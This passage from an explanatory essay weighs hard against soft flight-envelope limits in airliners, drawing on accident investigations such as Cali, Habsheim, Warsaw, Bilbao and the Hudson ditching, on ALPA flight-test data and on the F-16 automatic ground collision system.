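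Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member who dissented in part from the report, argued that many pilots misunderstood HOLD. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed when a 787, which uses essentially the same logic, failed to maintain its speed in HOLD. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals. Sumwalt said nothing was done for the 777, although a simulator instructor told investigators he had learned about the problem from a 2012 update to the 777's manual.

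The NTSB's probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally lost automatic speed control, monitored airspeed poorly and began a go-around too late. It listed the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, as contributing factors. Asiana placed more of the blame on the design. In its submission to the investigation, the airline cited inconsistent autothrottle logic and an alert that came too late for recovery, and asked for cockpit changes (AIN, 2014).

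The crash is weak evidence against soft limits as such, because the pilot did not deliberately push through one. He did not realise how slowly he was flying, and a routine movement of the thrust levers had removed the protection he was counting on.

### Would an Airbus have been saved?

The pilot's comparison with the A320 suggests that alpha-floor might have prevented the crash. The NTSB's summary of its findings does not include this claim, but its timeline allows a rough check of it.

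Suppose an Airbus with the same reference speed of 132 knots had followed the same path and slowed at the same rate. If the reference speed were 1.23 times its stall speed, it would stall at about 107 knots. Alpha-floor would trigger full thrust at about 1.08 times the stall speed, or about 116 knots. Flight 214 slowed through 116 knots roughly 13 seconds before impact, about 150 feet above the ground. Alpha-floor would therefore have triggered full thrust about two seconds before the last point at which a go-around was likely to succeed.

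That margin is very small, since Flight 214 was losing about one knot per second and a threshold three knots lower would have been too late. The A320 also inhibits alpha-floor below 100 feet on landing, and Flight 214 passed that height about eight seconds before impact, at around 111 knots. However, alpha-floor responds to angle of attack, and the pilot was pulling the nose up, which could have triggered it sooner than this calculation suggests.

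A cut-off near the ground makes sense because sudden full thrust just before touchdown could carry an aircraft off its intended path during an otherwise normal landing. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), an advisory report to the FAA, accepts that manufacturers may inhibit low-energy alerts or protection at very low heights. It also reproduces FAA guidance that warns that automatic thrust can interfere with normal manoeuvring by changing the speed and flight path unexpectedly.

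An A320 crew might also have heard the automated "speed, speed, speed" call before alpha-floor triggered, and a few more seconds of warning could have helped as much as the automatic thrust. The hard limit on angle of attack would probably have helped least. The 777's stick shaker stopped after about two seconds, and the aircraft appears to have hit the seawall because it was low and short of thrust, without stalling. An Airbus would probably have given the crew a better chance, but mainly through its alerts and automatic thrust, which Boeing could have provided without adopting hard limits.

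The comparison also assumes that the crew would have reached the same situation in an Airbus. With a different autothrottle, they might have kept their speed or made some other mistake.

### After the crash

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to require Boeing to provide better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive, and for a panel to design low-energy alerts suited to each phase of flight. None of the 15 recommendations to the FAA called for changing the HOLD logic.

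The FAA gave the alerting task to the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group in 2018. The group had already recommended low-airspeed alerts in 2011 and again in March 2013, four months before the crash, but no new operational requirements had followed. In its 2021 report, the group proposed that new airliners have a timely alert whenever they are too slow, too low and short of thrust in a normal landing configuration. Manufacturers could add automatic thrust but would not have to. The proposal covered new designs and major changes to existing ones, so it would not have required airlines to modify the 777s they were already flying.

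## Pulling up from terrain and out of a dive

The main argument for soft limits is that a pilot may need more from the aircraft than a hard limit allows. Aviation Today (1999) described a pilot who sees rock filling the windscreen and who, in an aircraft with soft limits, can pull 5 g if he believes he needs that much. Rogers writes that a 777 can exceed 4 g at some weights and loadings. He accepts that anything above about 3.8 g may damage the structure, but points out that hitting the ground would cause more damage.

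This argument is about emergencies in which a pilot has to pull up as hard as possible. The two main ones are escaping from terrain and recovering from a steep dive, and they require different things from the aircraft.

### Test flights in an A330 and a 777

In controlled flight into terrain, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising it is there. A ground proximity warning gives them between 5 and 60 seconds' notice, depending on the system. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot then applies full thrust and raises the nose at about 3° per second to between 15° and 20°, stopping earlier if the stick shaker starts. The slow rate guards against stalling or overstressing the aircraft. With Airbus's technique, the pilot pulls the stick fully back and relies on the computers to guard against both.

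Rogers and three colleagues from the Air Line Pilots Association tested these techniques in a 777-300 at Seattle, and three of them then did so in an A330-200 at Toulouse. Two of the four had taught or held command at the US Air Force's test pilot school. None held a licence rating for either aircraft, but the three who flew the A330 had considerable experience of the A320, which has similar controls.

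They flew each aircraft in a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, pulled up at a set altitude, and compared a moderate pull with an aggressive one. They did this at approach speed with the wheels and flaps down, and again at a typical descent speed with everything retracted.

| Aircraft and speed | Pull | Load factor | Height lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | 3.2° per second | 1.38 g | 75 or 82 ft | 7.8 s |
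| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | Full back stick, 6.0° per second | 1.44 g | 35 or 52 ft | 5.3 s |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | 3.2° per second | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | Full back stick, 5.5° per second | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | 4.0° per second | 1.6 g | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | 7.6° per second | 1.7 g | 67 ft | 4.8 s |
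| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 3.5° per second | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 6.0° per second | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s |

Two rows give alternative heights because the study's text and its data table disagree. Rogers also measured how far ahead the aggressive pull was when the moderate one had climbed back to its starting height. In the A330, the lead was 115 feet at approach speed and 172 feet at 250 knots. In the 777, it was 50 and 140 feet.

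Full back stick was better on every measure in the A330. The 777 results were less consistent. At approach speed, the aggressive pull lost more height than the moderate one, although the simulator had predicted the opposite. During the aggressive pull, the pilot raised the nose to 30° and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft lost speed and stopped climbing after gaining about 900 feet, at 105 knots and full thrust.

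Rogers distinguishes between open-loop and closed-loop performance. In an open-loop pull, the pilot makes a fixed input and accepts the aircraft's response. In a closed-loop pull, the pilot keeps correcting towards a target, such as a nose-up attitude of 17.5°. The team found no distinct advantage for the 777's soft limits in open-loop pulls. In closed-loop pulls, the pilots reached their targets sooner and more consistently in the Airbus. In the 777, they often overshot the target attitude by 2° or 3° when they pulled hard, though they could still pull abruptly without fear of a stall or overstress.

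They also concluded that airlines could not reasonably ask ordinary crews to pull at exactly 3° per second, because no cockpit instrument shows the rate and even the evaluators struggled to hold it. Before the study, no American airline flying Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft had adopted the full-back-stick technique, because none thought it prudent. United Airlines changed its procedure because of the tests. Until then, its crews had flown an aircraft with hard limits as though it had none, and so had lost much of the limits' benefit.

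### What the tests could not show

The table contains one run for each condition, and the two aircraft flew at different weights and speeds, so small differences between the aircraft mean little. The team also had to change some of the manoeuvres at the last minute because of safety concerns raised at the briefing. Comparisons between techniques within each aircraft are more reliable, especially for the A330.

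A more basic limitation is that no run reached 2.5 g. Neither aircraft's wing can produce that much lift at approach speed, and the hardest pull at 300 knots reached 2.25 g. The pilots never entered the region where a soft limit allows more than a hard one, so the tests could hardly have shown the soft limit's advantage.

Some arithmetic suggests that pulling 3.5 g instead of 2.5 g would have saved only a few feet in stopping the descent. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, would stop descending within about 6.5 feet at a steady 2.5 g and within about 4 feet at 3.5 g. Nearly all the height loss in the tests occurred while the nose was still coming up and the load was building, which is why a quick, confident pull mattered so much. The extra 1 g would be more useful afterwards. Holding it for two seconds would put the aircraft about 64 feet higher, which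 could be enough to clear a ridge, but only if the aircraft were flying fast enough for the wing to supply the lift.

Engine thrust may matter as much. Rogers calculates that 22,000 pounds of extra thrust, roughly the difference between the lowest and highest engine ratings on the 777-200, would let a 400,000-pound aircraft at 300 knots climb 1,673 feet per minute faster. That would add nearly 280 feet over ten seconds, minus some height for the time the engines take to accelerate, which was three to four seconds in the tests. Boeing sets a hard limit on thrust, so in some terrain escapes a 777 pilot might have too little thrust but more load factor available than he could use.

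### Why the team still preferred soft limits

The team found no distinct advantage for soft limits but still preferred them. Rogers calls this preference "a subjective judgement", based on his view that designers cannot foresee every emergency.

The finding and the preference are compatible because they concern different emergencies. The tests measured performance in a foreseen manoeuvre, with a known procedure and pilots who knew what was coming. No test programme can measure performance in situations that nobody has thought of, so a person could accept every number in the table and still want soft limits for those situations.

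The tests do bear on the choice between hard and soft limits, however. If a hard limit gives crews a quicker and more consistent escape from terrain, then replacing it with a soft one gives up that advantage in every such escape, in return for a benefit in rare cases of unknown frequency. Controlled flight into terrain was the leading cause of fatal aviation accidents when Rogers wrote, so that loss was not small. The finding on consistency is more credible because the pilots who reported it would have preferred the other design to win, although their experience of the A320 may have helped them fly the A330 well.

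Rogers's team suggested a way for the 777 to keep the benefits of both hard and soft limits. Its computers would treat a violent pull as a request for maximum performance and raise the nose as fast as the angle-of-attack and load factor limits allowed. A pilot who needed still more could then pull past those limits.

### Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, was descending towards Cali in Colombia with 163 people aboard. The crew had accepted a change of runway that left them too little time to prepare. One of the pilots entered "R" into the navigation computer, expecting the Rozo beacon near the airport, but the computer selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft towards it. By the time the crew turned back, mountains lay between them and Cali.

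The ground proximity warning sounded 12 seconds before the recording ended. According to the NTSB, which assisted the Colombian investigators, the aircraft was then flying at about 240 knots and descending at 1,400 to 1,500 feet per minute. That was almost exactly the descent that Rogers later used in his tests. Within two seconds the first officer was adding thrust and raising the nose. After he had pulled for three seconds, the nose reached 20.6° and the stick shaker activated. He eased the nose down until the shaking stopped, pulled until it started again, and kept pulling to the angle at which the wing stalls.

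The aircraft climbed 436 feet from its lowest point and struck trees at the top of a ridge, tail first. It cleared the ground itself but crashed on the far side, and only four people survived.

The speedbrakes, panels on the wings that the crew had raised to descend faster, stayed fully extended throughout. Neither pilot noticed, and the airline's escape procedure did not include checking the speedbrakes. On a 757, pushing the thrust levers forward in flight does not retract them.

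Colombia's investigators finished their report in September 1996. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (2022, the date on the FAA's online copy) attributes the accident mainly to the crew's planning, use of the automation, loss of terrain awareness and failure to abandon the approach. It lists the extended speedbrakes as a contributing factor. According to an initial performance study in the report, if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting the escape, the aircraft could have been 150 feet above the point where it hit, and might have cleared the trees. If they had retracted them immediately and also held the nose exactly at the angle that triggers the stick shaker, it could have been 300 feet above that point.

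Rogers takes the second figure as a sign that a fly-by-wire aircraft "may have made a difference". The investigators estimated only what a better-flown 757 could have done, but their estimate applies fairly well to an Airbus. On an A330, the speedbrakes retract automatically when the pilot applies full thrust, and the computers would have held the angle of attack near its maximum while he kept the stick back. It is harder to tell how much of the gain would have come from the hard limit, because the 300-foot estimate combines earlier retraction of the speedbrakes with perfect control of the nose, and neither estimate isolates the effect of better control of the nose.

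The Cali accident doesn't support the case for soft limits. The 757 had no envelope protection to stop the first officer from pulling as hard as he liked. He reached the stick shaker within seconds, so angle of attack limited the pull-up, and being allowed to exceed 2.5 g would not have helped him. He had full authority over the wing but only a vibrating column to guide him to its best angle of attack, and he flew first below that angle and then above it.

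The NTSB asked the FAA to require all airliners to have a visual display of angle of attack, and to require training in its use. The display would help the pilot find the limit without enforcing it. The NTSB also wanted new aircraft types to retract their speedbrakes automatically during an escape from terrain. Boeing's engineers warned that automatic retraction on the 757 might first drop the nose, leading the pilot to pull harder, and then raise the nose too high as the engines reached full thrust. Fly-by-wire computers can smooth out that movement. The 777 had no automatic retraction when Rogers wrote, and he recommended adding it.

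### China Airlines 006

Rogers's main example of a dive is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with conventional controls and 274 people aboard. On 19 February 1985 it was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outermost right engine lost power. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes what followed. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot, which could not use the rudder, kept turning the control wheel further left to compensate. After about a minute, the autopilot had reached the limit of its authority. The aircraft began to roll right while the captain concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed.

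The captain disconnected the autopilot without having applied any rudder. The 747 rolled onto its back, its nose dropped to almost 70° below the horizon, and it fell into cloud. He saw the horizon line on his instrument spin and concluded the instrument had failed. He regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the real horizon. It levelled off at about 9,500 feet, having fallen more than 31,000 feet in under three minutes. Two people suffered serious injuries.

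The flight recorder shows peaks of 4.8 g and 5.1 g during the descent, about twice the 2.5 g that an Airbus would have allowed. Rogers cites the flight as one in which a crew "needed or used" more than that limit. The recording confirms that the crew used more, but not that they needed it.

The first peak came at about 30,500 feet and the second at about 19,100 feet, but neither ended the dive. Some time after the first, the recorded airspeed fell as low as 54 knots, although that part of the data is unreliable. The captain remembered slowing to between 80 and 100 knots. He was pulling hard without knowing which way up he was, so the pulls may have done as much to prolong the upset as to end it.

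The successful recovery was gentler. The captain recalled a speed of about 180 knots as the aircraft left the cloud, and the recorder shows 221 knots at the bottom. The NTSB gives the stall speed at that weight as about 155 knots. Available load factor rises with the square of speed, so the wing could have produced about 1.3 g at 180 knots and 2 g at 221 knots. If those speeds are right, a 2.5 g limit would have made no difference to the final pull-out. We can't tell what would have happened higher up with such a limit, because it would have changed every manoeuvre before the pull-out.

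Defenders of the Airbus design reply that a protected aircraft would never have entered the dive, since Flight 006 went far beyond the bank and pitch limits of normal law. The NTSB did not examine this claim. It found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The reply is still strong while the system is working, because bank and pitch limits exist to contain this kind of error.

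The argument for letting pilots exceed 2.5 g is strongest after a failure or in an extreme upset, when the computers can drop the bank and pitch limits but keep the load factor limit. An Airbus that has lost the protections against entering a dive can therefore still restrict how hard the pilot pulls to get out of one. Flight 006 is not an example of this situation.

### How much height a harder pull saves

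Rogers also describes a case in a Boeing 727 simulator, where a pilot recovered from a severe upset by pulling between 3.5 g and 4 g. He lost over 5,000 feet and levelled off less than 5,000 feet above the ground. Rogers judges that at 2.5 g the pilot would have lost significantly more altitude and faced a much higher risk of hitting the ground.

The general relationship is easy to work out if the speed stays constant and the load comes on at once. For an aircraft flying at speed V in a dive of angle θ, with load factor n and gravitational acceleration g,

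height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)].

At 350 knots this gives the following.

| Dive angle | 2.5 g | 3.75 g | 4.9 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 930 ft | 520 ft | 370 ft |
| 60° | 3,120 ft | 1,810 ft | 1,310 ft |

In the steeper dive, using the whole 50% structural margin saves about 1,300 feet. An aircraft that starts its recovery between 1,810 and 3,120 feet above the ground would crash if it pulled 2.5 g but clear the ground if it pulled 3.75 g, provided the structure held. A soft limit would let the pilot use that margin.

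The aircraft is also falling at over 500 feet per second, so starting the pull two and a half seconds earlier would save as much height. Rogers says that airliners usually have no g meter and that pilots of conventional aircraft may delay or weaken a recovery for fear of damaging the aircraft. He adds that the 777 gives no specific warning when it passes 2.5 g, only a heavier column. Which design loses less height therefore depends again on how pilots behave, and nobody has tested this in real dives.

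### The load calculation

Rogers also argues that 2.5 g understates the strength of a lightly loaded aircraft. Engineers set the figure for the aircraft at its heaviest. If an A320 weighs 169,750 pounds at takeoff and pulls 2.5 g, its wings must support 2.5 × 169,750, or 424,375 pounds. With the 50% margin, they should bear about 636,560 pounds before they fail. At 130,000 pounds, near the end of a flight, that load corresponds to 636,560 ÷ 130,000, or about 4.9 g.

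Rogers himself warns against relying on the 4.9 g figure. Citing a conversation with Alain Garcia, then Airbus's senior vice-president for engineering, he reports that no engineering analysis supported it. The regulations require the structure to withstand only about 3.8 g at every fuel load.

One reason for caution is that the calculation treats the aircraft as a single weight hanging from a wing. An engine weighs the same whether the fuel tanks are full or empty, so at 4.9 g its mounting has to hold nearly twice the load it would at 2.5 g. The wing also bends differently as the fuel inside it burns off.

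Flight 006 gives a rough check of this method. The 747SP could take off at up to about 700,000 pounds and weighed about 440,000 at the time of the upset. The same method would put its breaking point at around 6 g, and it survived 5.1 g. The wings were left bent upwards by two or three inches at the tips, which was within Boeing's tolerances. The tail was damaged much more severely. Aerodynamic forces tore off large parts of both horizontal stabilisers, including most or all of each outboard elevator, and cut the lines of one hydraulic system. The calculation was roughly right about the wings, but it would not have predicted the tail damage, which came closest to killing everyone on board.

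Rogers's point is more defensible without the 50% margin. A heavy A320 at 2.5 g bears the same load as a 130,000-pound A320 at about 3.3 g. Rogers proposed research into a limiter that would adjust the maximum g for weight, speed and balance. It would still be a hard limit, and engineers would first have to show that the engine mounts, tail and other parts could withstand the higher g.

### A hard limit with a cut-out switch

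Rogers's preferred design combines the two philosophies. The aircraft would have hard limits, so that a frightened pilot could pull fully back on the controls and get consistent performance. If he needed more, he could use an "instinctive cut-out" switch, which would disable the limits rather than override them.

The proposal fits the results of his own flight tests, since crews would keep the full-back-stick technique that worked in the A330. Its weakness is that the switch removes the angle-of-attack limit along with the load factor limit. A pilot might gain from losing the load factor limit in a fast dive, but load factor is not the constraint in an escape like the one at Cali. A pilot who pressed the switch in such an escape would lose the angle-of-attack limit that was keeping the wing performing at its best, and someone who sees a mountain ahead is likely to press any switch that might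 give more performance. A switch that raised only the load factor limit, like the two-stage button Rogers suggested elsewhere, would avoid this problem, but it would not help a crew whose angle-of-attack protection was acting on false data.

Rogers cites the F-16 fighter, which also has hard limits, as an example of designers getting a limit wrong. They had not predicted that the aircraft could settle into a deep stall, a stable descent at a very high angle of attack. When pilots entered one in flight, the control system did not give them enough authority to recover, and they had to eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override. This case supports Rogers's premise better than either of his airliner cases, because the limit itself prevented recovery from an unforeseen situation.

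### Automatic recovery in the F-16

A system can also start the pull-up itself, rather than only limit what the pilot can do. In 1999 Airbus was considering automatic recovery after a ground proximity warning for the airliner that became the A380. Rogers called the idea "unconscionable" if the pilot could not override it. Crews had received false terrain warnings at high altitude in holding patterns, where aircraft circle one above another, because the radar altimeter had locked onto the aircraft below. An automatic climb after such a warning could take the aircraft into the traffic above it.

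In 2014 the US Air Force began using a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on the F-16. It continually predicts the path the fighter would follow in a recovery and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the ground and the pilot has not acted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls about 5 g, and then returns control. It is meant especially for pilots who are disoriented, or who have lost consciousness under high g and cannot respond to a warning.

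Its developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. The automation can start a recovery without the pilot's input, even when the pilot is unconscious. A conscious pilot keeps final authority and can override the system at any time.

The system waits so long because of the second aim. If it acted early, it would keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they would come to distrust it or switch it off. A fighter can wait this long because it pulls out so sharply. By the formula above, an aircraft in a 60° dive needs about 2.4 times as much height to recover at 2.5 g as at 5 g. On an airliner, the system would have to act earlier, when the crew might still be about to recover by themselves and a false alarm would be harder to tell from a real one.

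## Airbus limits near and on the ground

Near the ground, a crew has little speed or height to spare, so a limit that removes a few degrees of pitch or a few seconds of braking can change the outcome of a landing. In four A320 accidents between 1988 and 2009, the automatic systems worked as designed, and critics later blamed them for some or all of the damage.

### Habsheim

On 26 June 1988, an A320 that Air France had received two days earlier flew low over the airfield at Habsheim in eastern France during an air show. It hit the trees beyond the runway, sank into the forest and caught fire. Three of the 136 people aboard died in the fire.

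The captain, Michel Asseline, ran A320 training at Air France. According to the *Final Report* (1988) by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, he planned to fly past at 100 feet with the wheels and flaps down, slowing until the aircraft reached alpha-max, the largest angle of attack the computers allow. The first officer would add thrust to hold that height and then, on Asseline's signal, apply full power for a climbing turn. Asseline also planned to switch off alpha-floor, because it would have automatically applied full thrust and cut short the slow pass. He told the first officer he had done the manoeuvre twenty times. BEA accepted the number but doubted he had done it so close to the ground.

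The crew identified the airfield late and began their descent too close to it, so the engines stayed at idle. The aircraft was still descending at 600 feet per minute when it passed 100 feet, and it levelled off at about 30 feet. The trees began 60 metres beyond the end of the runway and averaged 39 feet high.

| Seconds before impact (approximate) | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 ft | 151 knots | Descent continues below the planned height |
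| 13 | 40 ft | 132 knots | Captain begins to level off |
| 5 | About 30 ft | 122 knots | Captain applies full thrust |
| 1 | About 30 ft | 112 knots | Stick is fully back; fans at 67% of rated speed |
| 0 | About 30 ft | 114 knots | Fans at 83–84%; tail about to hit the trees |

Right after the crash, the crew said the engines had not delivered the thrust the captain asked for. BEA checked the flight data recorder, the engine noise on the cockpit voice recorder and the soundtrack of a spectator's video. All three showed the engines accelerating as soon as the captain moved the levers. Jet engines are slow to respond from idle, and these took four seconds to go from 29% to 67% and one more to reach 83%. The certification rules concern the thrust available eight seconds after the pilot asks for it, but the aircraft reached the trees in about five. Investigators who repeated the manoeuvre in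 flight also felt that the engines were not responding.

The video is especially useful because technicians initially misread eight seconds of the flight data, probably due to dust or a fold in the tape. They recovered the data after cleaning the tape, and the video's soundtrack confirmed the engine speeds independently of anything aboard the aircraft.

### Did the computers deny the captain a climb?

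The better-known claim about Habsheim is that the flight control computers stopped the captain from climbing. Code7700, a pilots' website, argues that the aircraft overrode him and that its engines accelerated more slowly than expected. It also objects that an Air France captain led the investigation. According to the BEA, the crew never questioned the flight controls, although both pilots reserved their comments on the draft report for the courts.

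The recordings partly support the claim. Alpha protection engaged about four seconds before impact, when the angle of attack passed 14.5°. The angle then reached only about 15°, below the 17.5° limit. However, the captain had been holding the stick only 6° or 7° back and did not pull it to the stop until the last second or two. BEA calculated that an earlier or faster pull could have produced a larger angle. It would also have produced more drag, and the aircraft would still have hit the trees unless the captain had applied thrust sooner.

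BEA's calculation changed the captain's pull on the stick but kept the same control laws, so it does not directly show what an aircraft without the limit would have done. A rough estimate suggests the result would have been similar. If a larger angle of attack had added lift equal to a tenth of the aircraft's weight for the last two seconds, the aircraft would have risen about 6 feet. It was already about 9 feet below the average treetop, and its tail was lower still.

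Alpha-floor would not have saved the aircraft either. It does not operate below 100 feet, and it was set to trigger at an angle of attack of 15°, which the aircraft reached only at about the time the captain applied full thrust himself.

The limit may have prevented a worse crash. Pulling the stick fully back at 112 knots could have stalled an unprotected aircraft. This one sank slowly into the trees, and nobody died from the impact itself. The BEA did not credit the protection with this in its findings, so it remains a plausible inference.

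BEA thought the protection might have influenced the captain's decision to fly the manoeuvre. It reasoned that pilots of older aircraft would probably not have considered flying so close to the stall at that height. A320 training emphasised the protections, and its low-speed demonstrations began with the engines already producing substantial thrust, so the aircraft climbed away at once. BEA recommended reminding A320 pilots that the protections do not remove the usual performance limits of slow flight, such as high drag.

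The investigators were firm that the causes were the low height, the low and falling speed, the idling engines and the late application of thrust. They said more tentatively that the A320's new features "may have inspired" overconfidence.

### Warsaw

The next accident involved a limit unrelated to stalling. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw, ran off the end of the wet runway, went over an earth bank and burned. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* records that two of the 70 people aboard died. They were the first officer and a passenger who, according to the University of Bielefeld, was overcome by smoke.

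The control tower had warned the crew of wind shear, so they flew the approach faster than usual, as their manual instructed. According to the University of Bielefeld's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft touched down so lightly that the left landing gear leg did not compress enough for the computers to register a landing. The spoilers and thrust reversers deployed about nine seconds late.

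The A320 of that time raised its ground spoilers only when both main gear legs had compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both legs to compress. These conditions were hardest to meet after a fast landing on a wet runway, because the wing was still producing enough lift to keep weight off the wheels and the tyres could slide over the water without spinning up. Raising the spoilers would have removed that lift and pressed the wheels down, but the computers raised them only after detecting weight on the wheels or sufficient wheel speed.

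This interlock is a hard limit, but it falls outside envelope protection because it restricts when the crew can start an action, rather than the aircraft's speed, bank or angle of attack. The sensor readings at Warsaw were correct, unlike those in some later accidents. The left landing gear leg was uncompressed, so the logic kept the spoilers down even though the aircraft had already landed.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that much of the online debate about the crash contained no numbers, which made it impossible to judge how much the computers mattered. An aircraft rolling at 150 knots covers nearly 2,300 feet in nine seconds if it doesn't slow down, and it needs that much more runway. The delay mattered a great deal, but so did the extra speed and the wet surface.

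Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions after the wind shear warning. It also found that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes, spoilers and reversers, and recommended a way for crews to use such devices in an emergency. The interlock contributed to the overrun, but it protects other flights by preventing the spoilers and reversers from deploying in the air.

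Airbus later changed the logic. On newer A320s, the spoilers extend partway once one landing gear leg has compressed and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. The loss of lift helps compress the other leg, and the spoilers then extend fully. Pilots still cannot override the interlock, but it now requires less evidence that the aircraft has landed.

### Bilbao

On the night of 7 February 2001, Iberia Flight 1456 was approaching Bilbao in gusty air with 143 people aboard. A pilot with 423 hours of flying experience was at the controls under the captain's supervision. Below 200 feet, the A320 flew through an updraught, a downdraught and a second updraught, and then lost airspeed as a tailwind built up. Both pilots pulled back to flare, but the nose hardly rose. The aircraft struck the runway slightly nose-down while descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, and its nose gear collapsed. The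 impact reached 4.75 g and damaged the aircraft beyond economic repair. Twenty-five people were injured, one seriously, apparently all during the evacuation.

CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), from the Spanish accident investigation commission, found that alpha protection had prevented the flare. With full flaps, this protection normally engages at an angle of attack of 12°. The software on this aircraft, a version called L80, instead used an anticipated angle:

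anticipated angle = actual angle + f × rate of increase in degrees per second.

The factor f is zero when the stick is less than 5° back and one when it is more than 10° back, and it rises steadily in between. Suppose a gust has raised the angle of attack to 9° and the angle is increasing by 4° per second. If the pilot is pulling the stick back by less than 5°, the anticipated angle is 9° and the protection stays off, but if he is pulling by more than 10°, the anticipated angle is 13° and the protection engages. Airbus added this term so that the protection would engage earlier in a violent manoeuvre. At Bilbao, gusts caused the rapid increase in angle of attack, and the pilots' combined pull soon passed 10° because the computers add the two stick inputs.

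The actual angle of attack never exceeded 10°, so the wing was not close to stalling. Even with the protection engaged, the pilots should have been able to command an angle of up to 15°. CIAIAC suggested that the phugoid damping term might explain why they could not. This term lowers the nose when airspeed falls, and just before touchdown, the computers may have responded to the loss of airspeed in the tailwind as if it were part of a phugoid.

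To leave alpha protection, a pilot had to push the stick forward to 8° for a fifth of a second or to half a degree for more than half a second. A crew sinking fast towards a runway had good reason to keep pulling back instead. The captain applied full thrust to go around when the aircraft was below 50 feet, but the idling engines could not respond in time.

Airbus tested this explanation by simulation. Its engineers worked out the winds from the flight recorder data, then put those winds and the pilots' stick movements into a simulator, which reproduced the flight. The match was partly guaranteed, because they had calculated the winds from differences between the flight and an earlier simulation. Older software without the anticipation term could not reproduce the aircraft's behaviour. This second result is more informative and supports the view that the term was necessary for the accident,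 though it does not show how hard the landing would have been without it.

CIAIAC attributed the accident to the activation of the protection under a combination of gusts and stick inputs that the design had not considered. It was less certain how the accident could have been avoided. A smaller flap setting would have raised the threshold to 14.5°, which might have kept the protection from engaging. If one pilot had pulled back on the stick instead of both, the software would probably not have predicted a dangerous angle, and an earlier go-around might have prevented the impact. Of the four accidents, this is the clearest case of a hard limit causing damage, and there is no sign that the limit prevented anything worse.

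In a similar earlier case, in September 1999, alpha protection prevented an A320 from flaring gently at St. John in Canada. The aircraft touched down short of the marked threshold and hit construction barriers. Canadian investigators also cited optical illusions and the crew's late recognition of the danger.

### The software change

Until new software was ready, Airbus told crews of affected aircraft to approach faster and with less flap in gusty conditions, and to go around at once if the ground proximity system sounded a "sink rate" warning below 200 feet. The new version, L81, removed the anticipation term from the A320. It also let pilots leave alpha protection below 200 feet without pushing the stick forward. They could keep pulling it back by up to 8° as long as the angle of attack was at least 2° below the threshold. French regulators required the change on the A319, A320 and A321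 by December 2002.

Removing the anticipation term addressed the Bilbao accident more directly than the new exit did. The two pilots' combined pull exceeded 10°, so the exit alone might not have released the protection while they kept pulling that hard.

FlightGlobal reported that this was the second time Airbus had modified the alpha protection law on these aircraft. In *Accident of an Iberia Airbus A 320 in Bilbao*, the journalist van Beveren described the change as giving pilots more authority over the automation. This is true when the wing is well short of a stall, because the new software is less likely to interfere with a pilot's commands. But alpha-max remained a hard limit. As with the interlock after Warsaw, Airbus changed the conditions for applying the limit and left final authority with the computers.

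### The Hudson

The software change did not remove the damping term, which weakened the captain's flare when US Airways Flight 1549 ditched eight years later.

The protection was active partly because the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, soon after the geese destroyed the engines. He did this before the checklist called for it, and the crew never got far enough in the checklist to reach that step. NTSB investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have stayed in normal law without the unit, and that keeping the stall protection improved the outcome even though it had weakened the flare.

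For most of the descent, the aircraft flew at or slightly below the lowest speed the crew could select, though the captain thought he had kept a safe margin above it. It slowed further near the water. The crew needed the "speed, speed, speed" alert, but it stayed silent because repeated ground proximity warnings took priority. Airbus had ranked the alerts to avoid overloading pilots. The NTSB recommended that the ditching checklist include switching off the ground proximity warnings during the final descent.

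The investigators found that the low speed made the flare difficult and contributed to the high rate of descent and the damage to the fuselage. At the recommended speed, alpha protection would not have engaged. The investigators were confident about the effects of the low speed, but they did not work out how much of the damage came from the weakened flare.

The 3.5° of angle of attack that the captain commanded but did not get could have slowed the descent significantly. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* quotes a performance study that found the aircraft was descending at 750 feet per minute when it hit the water. Suppose the extra angle had added lift equal to a tenth of the aircraft's weight for the two seconds that the stick was fully back. The rate of descent would have fallen by about 390 feet per minute, roughly half. The real benefit would have been smaller, because the nose takes time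 to rise and the extra drag would have slowed the aircraft. The same extra lift over the same two seconds would have raised the A320 at Habsheim by only about 6 feet, which suggests that limiting the pilot's nose-up command matters more in a flare than in a last-second attempt to clear an obstacle.

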